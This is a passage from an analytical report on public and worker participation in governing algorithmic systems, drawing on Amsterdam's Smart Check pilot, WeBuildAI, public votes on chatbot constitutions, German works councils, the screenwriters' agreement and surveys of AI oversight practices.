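In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

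| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first two measures and Dutch applicants worse by the third. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, a model generally can't be fair by all of these measures at once. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

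To correct the bias, the team reweighted the training data. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. It did the reverse for applications that hadn't needed investigation. This nearly closed the gap between the two groups but widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

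The city also tested its caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do before they automate a job. The caseworkers had the opposite biases and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Amsterdam promised in the Overheid.nl algorithm register to use the pilot to determine whether the new way of working was better for its residents. The pilot ran in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

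More than half of the applications in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the team had probably set the threshold for a flag too low. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias had changed direction.

openresearch.amsterdam is kinder to the pilot. In its account, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If they didn't, nobody could properly compare the two. The journalists published the aggregate figures behind their version, so outsiders can at least check it, although the city ran the calculations and couldn't fully reproduce some of its own results.

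### Who stopped Smart Check

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. Earlier that month, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on its algorithms, had publicly urged it to stop. De Zwart argued that correcting the bias against migrants as a group could still leave the model unfair to a subgroup such as migrant women, and that the city would struggle to detect this. The elected city council agreed with the alderman's decision the following April. Its members had not learned about the project until the month it was due to launch. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

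openresearch.amsterdam says that citizen participation played a crucial role in the model's development. It clearly affected which factors the model used. But the Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months before the alderman did, and what he cited was the bias. He told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The council's warning may have made him more cautious, since he knew that recipients had objected in writing, but it didn't stop the pilot.

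A veto would have kept 1,600 people's applications out of the model and saved some of the money. It might also have ended the project before the city discovered, through the same tests, that its caseworkers were biased. Amsterdam has gone back to using those caseworkers and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the existing system, she replied that her group had always said it was discriminatory.

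She and other advocates had different priorities from the start. They wanted benefits to keep up with the cost of living, fewer demands for paperwork and less suspicion. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that would look for people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. None of this was on the agenda, because the city had asked recipients for their views on only one solution. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

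### WeBuildAI

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Someone has to choose which organisation gets each donation. Choosing a nearby one saves the volunteer time, but one farther away may serve poorer people. *WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes a way for the people involved to share this decision without meeting to discuss each donation.

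The participants were around two dozen staff, donors, volunteers and representatives of recipient organisations. The method had five steps:

1. Each participant considered which factors should matter, such as travel time, local poverty, access to food and how recently an organisation had received a donation.
2. The participant compared pairs of imaginary recipients and chose who should get the food. Software learned a model of that person's preferences from the answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rules.
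3. The participant looked at how each model worked and picked the one that represented them better.
4. When a donation came in, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients. The system combined the rankings with the Borda count, a voting method that gives more points to higher places.
5. A dispatcher at the charity saw the top recommendations and made the final choice.

Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave 46% of the weight to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

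Suppose there are three possible recipients and one model per group. First place earns two points, second place one and last place none. (The rankings here are invented.)

| Group and weight | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 46 | Pantry | Shelter | School |
| Recipient organisations, 24 | Shelter | Pantry | School |
| Volunteers, 19 | School | Shelter | Pantry |
| Donors, 11 | Shelter | School | Pantry |

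The shelter's score is (46 × 1) + (24 × 2) + (19 × 1) + (11 × 2) = 135. The pantry gets 116 and the school 49. The shelter wins even though the group with the most weight preferred the pantry, because no group put the shelter last.

Lee and colleagues tested the combined model on the charity's past donations. The model would have sent more food to organisations in poorer areas with worse access to food, without making volunteers travel further. Participants generally felt that their models represented them. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding where to send donations.

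This is still one of the clearest demonstrations that people can share control of many small decisions. The study was small, though, and its task was cooperative. Everyone wanted the food to reach someone who needed it, whereas a claimant and a fraud investigator may disagree about the purpose of the software. The researchers had also framed the question, so the participants' models could only be used to decide who should get the next delivery.

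A later project in Montréal used the same kind of comparison to change an image generator. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations on pictures of public spaces. The groups' ideas led to six criteria, and participants' judgements produced 37,710 comparisons between images, which Mushkani used to tune the model. Residents at a workshop then compared the tuned model's pictures with the original model's. They preferred the tuned model 700 times and the original 300 times, and had no preference in the other 1,100 comparisons.

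Residents who had a preference usually chose the tuned model, but more than half the time the tuning made no difference they cared about. Mushkani argues that designers should treat this neutrality as information instead of forcing people to pick a side. That seems right, because reporting only the 70% would make the residents sound much keener on the tuned model than they were.

### Public votes on a chatbot's principles

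Unlike the food charity, a company behind a general-purpose chatbot can't identify the people its decisions affect, so Anthropic and OpenAI have asked samples of the public instead.

In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for a model. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the votes were used to train a model.

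A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The team couldn't match the sample by race, and it screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on short statements and submitted 1,127 statements of their own. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests they thought a constitution couldn't achieve, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

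Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

If 95% of a large group and 60% of a group half its size support a statement, about 83% of people support it overall. Its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, and the cut-off was about 0.72, so it would be left out. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and would be included. The method protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it leaves out much of what people disagree about. The cut-off had no democratic basis, because the researchers chose it so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

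They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their concepts. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other model in language and maths. Human raters found the model trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless. The gap was 22 Elo points, which means they would prefer it about 53% of the time.

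Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is where most of the hard choices arise.

The public model remained an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. The change was real but small, and Anthropic decided which principle to take.

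### OpenAI's survey and what came after it

In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, rather than voting on rules.

OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI's staff adopted, postponed or rejected.

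The 80% is weaker evidence of public support than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model doing the ranking had already been trained on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. OpenAI also didn't show the final proposals to the people who ranked the answers, so nobody knows whether they would have endorsed them.

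It made sense for staff to review the proposals, because someone ranking a single answer has no reason to consider what would happen if a million people got it. But the review gave the company the final decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes public feedback as one of several sources of changes and says that staff from across the company's departments approve the final text. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and invited the public to comment on them.

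Anthropic consulted a narrower group on the 84-page constitution it published in January 2026. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), it had more than a dozen outside reviewers, including two people who teach at Harvard Law School, a California judge and a Vatican official. One reviewer, Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly accepts that the document is not a constitution in the legal sense, because it does not flow from the governed. Expert reviewers can discuss a long document in more depth than 1,002 people voting on single sentences, but they represent only themselves.

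Two proposals would give the public more power. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests having 100 randomly selected Americans choose three model constitutions and requiring AI companies that want federal contracts to adopt one of them. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) would let citizens propose and contest provisions, and a joint committee of citizens and developers would make the decisions. The constitution would record lasting disagreements alongside the majority's text, preserving some of what Anthropic's cut-off removed.

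Beltoft and colleagues tested their plan only in a computer simulation. A committee split evenly between developers and citizens kept harmful provisions out until more than 55% of citizens were trying to add them. Giving developers three-quarters of the seats almost eliminated the danger, but this was close to inevitable because the simulation assumed that developers never act in bad faith. A more useful finding is that the committee could not keep up with its work. It could handle 20 items a round but received 20 new proposals plus complaints about existing provisions, and it finished with a backlog of about 465 items even when everyone was honest.

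### German works councils

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, and elections normally take place every four years. The council has a right to a say over monitoring technology, and courts have interpreted this to include anything merely capable of monitoring people, which covers much ordinary office software.

An arbitration panel with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair settles disputes. If the employer goes ahead without the council's agreement or a panel decision, the council can ask a labour court to stop it. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI has also been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense without first proving it needs one.

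Suppose a company wants to use software that scores its call-centre staff on their tone of voice. The works council could insist that managers see only team averages, that the company delete recordings after a week, and that nobody be dismissed because of a score. These terms would go into a written agreement that the council can enforce.

The right has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court found that the employer wasn't using the tool to monitor staff, because it couldn't see what they typed. Software that changes or eliminates jobs without monitoring anyone may give the council only weaker rights to information and consultation. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces have a works council, although those that do tend to be large and cover roughly four in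 ten employees. Works councils represent staff, so they don't directly help customers or benefit claimants.

### The screenwriters' agreement

American screenwriters had no such law to rely on. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike in May 2023, partly over AI. The guild had asked the studios to regulate its use. According to the guild, the studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

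After 148 days on strike, the writers got considerably more than meetings. Under the agreement that 99% of voting members approved that October:

- AI can't be credited as a writer, and text it produces doesn't count as source material.
- A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.

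The first rule protects writers' pay as well as their pride, because a writer usually earns less for rewriting a script than for writing one. Without the rule, a studio could have a chatbot produce a poor first draft and then pay a writer the lower rate to fix it.

The agreement didn't ban AI from the studios or settle whether they could train AI on writers' scripts. The guild only reserved its right to object. The agreement also expired on 1 May 2026, so writers had to defend these terms again after three years. Works councils' rights, by contrast, stay in force unless parliament changes the law. Still, the studios' first offer and the final terms show the difference between consultation and bargaining about as directly as any real case does, because the same people raised the same concerns with the same employers, and the consequences of refusing changed.

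### Ireland's AI for Care strategy

Fórsa complained that none of the more than 30 organisations consulted on AI for Care represented workers, though as a union it has an interest in being consulted. The list may have included professional bodies or individual clinicians who know the work well, but they couldn't negotiate for staff. A nurse who explains at a workshop why an alert system won't work on a night shift still can't make her employer agree that ignoring an alert won't count against her.

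The number of organisations involved is a poor measure of participation, because a single works council can represent everyone who will have to work with the system every day, and a consultation with 30 groups can leave those people out.

### Whether workers' involvement changes anything

Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) found that European workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use advanced technologies such as robots and data analytics. This is the opposite of what employers sometimes argue, which is that stronger rights for workers will keep new technology out. Representatives may help to arrange training and reassure staff, or better-run firms may have more of both representation and technology. Either way, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that worker representatives mainly block new technology.

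Representation seems to affect how employers use the technology. Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2023) studied service workplaces in Germany and Norway, where worker representatives used their legal rights to negotiate limits on algorithmic management. In an earlier study of call centres, O'Brady and Doellgast (2021) linked union influence over performance monitoring to less emotional exhaustion among workers. Neither study was an experiment, and a union may have more influence where managers are already reasonable. But an effect would be easy to explain, because managers can't punish individual workers for pauses they can't see.

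There is less evidence about consultation without bargaining power, and it is not encouraging. In most of the 37 projects that Kim and colleagues reviewed, people took part while researchers were assembling data or after the system was in use. Even by the data stage, someone has usually already decided to build the system. Some projects also left out people indirectly connected to the system, such as the patients whose doctors would use it. Kim and colleagues cite interviews in which 70% of AI practitioners said the groups they had involved weren't inclusive enough.

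### Does more authority bring more change?

This table lists the cases roughly from most authority to least:

| Case | What participants could do | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| German works councils | Block monitoring technology until they agreed or a panel decided | Enforceable limits on how employers use it |
| US screenwriters | Bargain and strike | Contract terms on credit, pay and disclosure |
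| WeBuildAI | Rank recipients through their models, with a dispatcher choosing | In a test, more food for poorer areas |
| Montréal | Define criteria and judge images | A tuned model that residents preferred in a third of comparisons |
| Smart Check | Advise | The city removed some factors and went ahead |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Vote on principles, under rules the researchers set | An experimental model, and one principle in Claude |
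| OpenAI's survey | Rank answers | The changes to the Model Spec that staff accepted |
| AI for Care | Nothing, for workers' organisations, by Fórsa's account | Nothing that they could claim |

Only the first two groups won limits they could enforce against an organisation's wishes. Participants in the other groups mostly changed the contents of a system that others had already decided to build. So the groups with more authority also changed more, at least in what the organisation was allowed to do.

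The pattern holds less well if change is measured by how much of the system differed afterwards. The public rewrote about half the concepts in an entire constitution, despite having almost no power over Anthropic. Anthropic could easily allow this because no product depended on the result. Amsterdam's recipients got only a few factors removed, but from a model that the city was about to use on real applicants.

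These groups also differed in more than their authority. The writers could stop production, and works councils are backed by a century of German labour law and usually by a union. Giving a panel of welfare claimants the same formal veto might achieve less, because claimants can't strike and may fear the office that pays them. Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of having a right from the effect of being able to use it.

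Cases that nobody wrote up would be useful evidence. Researchers rarely publish a project that collapsed because participants stopped coming, and companies have little reason to announce that they asked staff about a system and ignored the answers. Some successes go unpublished too. If a welfare office dropped a planned system because claimants objected, before building anything, there would be no model to audit or pilot to evaluate, and the only record might be a line in the minutes.

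## Surveys of organisations, workers and the public

Surveys cover thousands of ordinary organisations that no court, journalist or researcher has examined, but they rely on people's descriptions of their own arrangements. The head of the benefits division could truthfully tell an interviewer that an official checks every flag, without mentioning the 90 seconds per claim or the missing payslips.

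### Owners, checks and off switches

The closest thing to an official statistic comes from a survey for DSIT, the UK's technology ministry. According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research Report*, interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, and analysts weighted the answers to represent firms by size and sector. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* reports how much human oversight businesses already using AI said they applied to its outputs or decisions.

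Three other surveys covered narrower groups. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) draws on answers from 118 financial firms. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), sponsored by the Australian government's National AI Centre, surveyed 418 people online in April and May 2025. All of them influenced AI strategy and worked at organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. ISACA (2026), a professional association that sells training and credentials in AI auditing and security, polled more than 3,400 auditors, security staff and similar specialists worldwide. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* adds a figure on shutdown procedures.

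| What respondents reported | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| At least some human input or checking | 84% of UK businesses using AI | DSIT |
| A person accountable for the firm's AI framework | 84% of UK financial firms using AI | Bank of England and FCA |
| Clearly designated roles with responsibility for the responsible use of AI | 25% | Fifth Quadrant |
| A mechanism for people to intervene in critical AI decisions | 37% | Fifth Quadrant |
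| Humans approve most AI actions before they happen | 36% | ISACA |
| A documented process for shutting down or overriding AI, tested regularly | 12% | ISACA |

Much of the difference between the first and fifth rows probably comes from the wording. "At least some" checking could mean someone glances at one output in fifty. Another 26% of ISACA's respondents said people review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% said people step in only when something alerts them. Adding these to the 36% gives 73% with some human involvement, which is much closer to the British figure. A further 20% didn't know how their organisation oversaw AI decisions.

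The two figures for owners are harder to reconcile. British financial firms already had to name senior managers for most of their business, so naming one for AI took little extra effort. The survey also came from regulators who can fine them. But most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies, so a customer with a complaint could still be told to ask different people. The answers included executives (72%), developers and data scientists (64%) and the staff who use the AI (57%).

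The regulators' sample is also unusual. About 75% of its firms used AI, while the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a figure of 21% for finance and real estate from DSIT's representative survey. The definitions and dates differ, but the plan notes that larger firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. Fifty of the 118 firms were UK banks, so the 84% is weak evidence about small credit brokers.

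Stopping a system seems to be the weakest point. In ISACA's poll, 56% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 20% didn't know who would be responsible if AI caused serious harm. According to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting AI down or overriding it. Their colleagues may know, but the respondents work in audit, security and governance, and a shutdown procedure that people in those roles haven't heard of may not be much use in an emergency.

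There are far fewer figures on whether organisations record overrides or test whether reviewers catch errors. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* quotes Kaan Esendemir, who builds AI systems for large companies, as saying that firms usually record the final outcome but not always the disagreement. This is one practitioner's experience, but it is consistent with Uber's difficulty in proving that its reviewers made a difference.

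### Confidence and practice

The Australian survey is the most useful for comparing organisations' beliefs about themselves with their practices, because the same people answered questions about both. On a scale from 0 to 10, 58% rated their organisation 8 or higher for ensuring that human control mechanisms were effectively integrated. Fifth Quadrant compares this with the 23% that had oversight measures designed for self-learning or autonomous systems, a gap of 35 points.

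That comparison is a little unfair, since an organisation whose AI neither learns nor acts by itself doesn't need those measures. Using the 37% with a mechanism for human intervention still gives a large gap of 21 points. Answers about appeals differ even more. Roughly eight in ten agreed that they had a timely process for people to challenge their AI systems, but only 36% said they had developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions. Some may rely on an ordinary complaints desk, while others probably agreed because the statement sounded like something a responsible organisation would do.

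Organisations with at least 1,000 employees scored 47 out of 100 on an index of 45 responsible practices, compared with 40 for those with 20 to 99 employees. The larger organisations made up 26% of the sample, far more than their share of Australian employers, so the overall figures probably overstate how well the typical firm does.

Fifth Quadrant later put the same questions online as a self-assessment, which nearly 250 organisations completed. Its report *Most Australian AI has no safety net* gives their average score as 44, against 43 in the original survey, and treats this as a sign that the figure is about right for the country. But two unrepresentative samples can easily produce the same average. Scores were also more spread out in the self-assessment, with 31% of organisations in the lowest band and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the survey. Of the organisations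 in the self-assessment, 45% had an AI risk or governance committee, while 21% had a way to give redress to members of the public harmed by an AI system.

Consultancies report still wider gaps, but they also sell advice on closing them. PwC's *Human oversight* (August 2026), based on research that the trade publication CIO.com carried out with PwC's British firm, reports that 93% of decision-makers called AI oversight important or critical, but only 7% had embedded it consistently across their organisation. PwC gives no sample size. Among IT leaders, 92% had "high levels of confidence" in their ability to override AI, and 23% were "completely confident" that staff understood its limits. Complete confidence is a higher bar than high confidence, so the wording explains part of that gap. PwC also reports that 63% of organisations place accountability for AI-supported decisions with the technology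 function. In the welfare office, this would make the head of IT answer for stopped payments even though the head of benefits set the caseload.

Deloitte's 2026 human capital survey, run with Oxford Economics, covered more than 9,000 business and HR leaders in 89 countries. According to People Managing People, 64% said AI and decision-making was very important to their success, and 5% considered themselves leading on it. We can learn almost nothing about oversight from these figures. Few organisations can lead at anything, so the second figure would be low even if most were doing well.

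### How many workers get a say

The broadest figures on consultation come from a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the results, which the OECD published in 2025. The survey covered software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, whether or not it used AI. According to the managers, almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives as one way of governing these tools.

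A manager might count a staff meeting held after the contract was signed as consultation, like the welfare office's meeting in June. The surveyed managers' most common concern, raised by 28% of those using such software, was that nobody clearly answered for a wrong decision. Nearly 90% said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or consultation, so many of the worried managers must have worked at firms with safeguards. The OECD says researchers still need to measure how well these safeguards work.

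In some surveys, workers are less likely than executives to say that employees influence decisions about AI. Business Report's *How leaders can gauge their team’s attitude for AI* cites an American survey in which 80% of executives believed that employees' perspectives shaped these decisions, compared with 27% of staff who don't manage anyone. However, ITPro's *The most useful thing a leader can do right now* describes a 2026 survey of 112,000 people worldwide by Culture Amp, which sells employee survey software. About eight in ten agreed that employees would be able to shape how their organisation uses AI.

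The two results conflict less than they seem to. Someone who expects to influence how she uses a chatbot may have had no part in the decision to buy it, and Culture Amp's respondents probably work for employers that take staff surveys seriously. Even among these respondents, only 58% said leaders had clearly explained the purpose of new AI tools, which is a minimum condition for consulting staff about them.

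Some workers may not know that their employer uses AI in ways they might want to discuss. In a May 2026 poll by the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, 7% of workers said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitored them, and 70% said it hadn't. The 70% must include people whose employers had nothing to disclose because they don't monitor anyone with AI, so it can't be used to estimate how common secret monitoring is.

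### Whether consultation improves the outcome

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the OECD surveyed employers and workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* reports that both training and consultation were associated with better outcomes for workers. The OECD planned to repeat these surveys in 2026.

The association could arise even if consultation did nothing. Suppose there are 100 well-managed firms, of which 80 consult their staff, and 100 badly managed ones, of which 20 do. AI improves the jobs of 70% of workers at every well-managed firm and 40% at every badly managed one, with or without consultation. If all the firms are the same size, the shares of workers with better jobs are:

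- firms that consult: (80 × 70% + 20 × 40%) ÷ 100 = 64%
- firms that don't: (20 × 70% + 80 × 40%) ÷ 100 = 46%

In a hypothetical case, a survey could find an 18-point advantage for consultation that came entirely from good management. Researchers can adjust for what they have measured, such as a firm's size or industry, but the quality of management is hard to measure.

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes an experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms. The researchers used a simulated management system whose settings they could change to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design and agreed on one that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve the work.

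This is good evidence that the two sides can find such a compromise when they can see the trade-offs, but weaker evidence about ordinary workplaces, where no researcher has built an adjustable model and the supplier may not offer the setting that workers want. German works councils also have legal powers in any discussion. Milanez calls for larger studies in more industries and countries.

### Where the 76% and the 31% came from

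At the Fórsa event, Joe O'Connor said that 76% of leaders thought their staff were enthusiastic about AI, while 31% of staff were. His figures come from an August 2025 survey of 1,399 people in the United States by Boston Consulting Group and Columbia Business School, which also produced the 80% and 27% above. According to Columbia Business School's *Employee Centricity in an AI World*, 76% of executives, 51% of middle managers and 31% of individual contributors agreed with the statement "Employees feel enthusiastic and optimistic about AI adoption in our organization".

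All three groups were therefore judging how employees in general felt. The 31% is the share of ordinary staff who thought employees were enthusiastic, not the share who were enthusiastic themselves. The meaning had already changed in the summary by Lovich, Meier and Taylor, who ran the survey. They wrote that 31% of individual contributors "expressed enthusiasm about adopting AI", which is easily restated as 31% being enthusiastic.

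In a separate question, respondents chose up to three emotions that described their own feelings about AI at their organisation. The figure for positive emotions was 63% among individual contributors and 96% among executives. Positive emotions are a broader category than enthusiasm, but ordinary staff were evidently a good deal happier than the 31% suggests. The executives may have assumed that everyone felt as they did. The difference between the groups is real, but it doesn't prove that executives misjudged their own staff, because the executives and staff in the sample may have worked for different companies.

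The Working in Ireland Survey also found little hostility to AI. Two researchers at University College Dublin and one at the Nevin Economic Research Institute, a union-backed body, surveyed more than 3,000 workers in 2025. About a third used AI at work, and only 1% wanted to curtail it because they feared for their jobs, according to the Irish Times' *Engagement with AI at work growing, survey finds* (2026). This is consistent with Callinan's statement that his members fear the terms and not the tools.

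In the Irish findings, 60% of workers who had received AI training said it lasted less than a day. The training tended to cover benefits more than risks, although it was warnings about likely errors that helped in Skitka's experiment.

### What the public would choose

Americans like almost every safeguard that pollsters offer them. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* gives these results from 2026 polling that supports the AFL-CIO's campaign on AI:

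| Statement | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|
| Workers must know if AI is monitoring them | 85% |
| Nobody should use AI without meaningful human oversight | 79% |
| Workers should share in the profits AI creates | 78% |
| Workers should have a voice in how employers implement AI | 72% |

A union federation has a stake in these answers, and few people would object to "meaningful" oversight in principle. The poll also concerns work, so it doesn't show whether voters would give benefit claimants a say, and none of the four statements mentions an appeal.

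The poll doesn't show whether voters value human oversight more than worker participation. More of them agreed with oversight (79% against 72%), but they didn't have to choose between the two. If every voter answered both questions, at least 51% (79 + 72 − 100) agreed with both statements, and we can't tell which one those people would give up. The percentages also don't reflect how strongly people agreed, so someone who mildly supports oversight and strongly supports worker participation counts equally towards both.

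To find out which safeguards people value most, a survey would need to make them choose between safeguards. Researchers could describe pairs of welfare offices with the same budget and ask people which one they would rather depend on. One office might give officials ten minutes per claim, another might promise an appeal within a week, and a third might pay for a panel of claimants that can reject the software. By varying these features across many pairs, the researchers could estimate how much of one safeguard people would trade for another.

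The answers would still depend on what people believed about each safeguard. Many would probably choose the office with the human reviewer, but they might choose differently if the researchers first told them that she catches about four in ten wrong flags, the same rate as several groups in the experiments.
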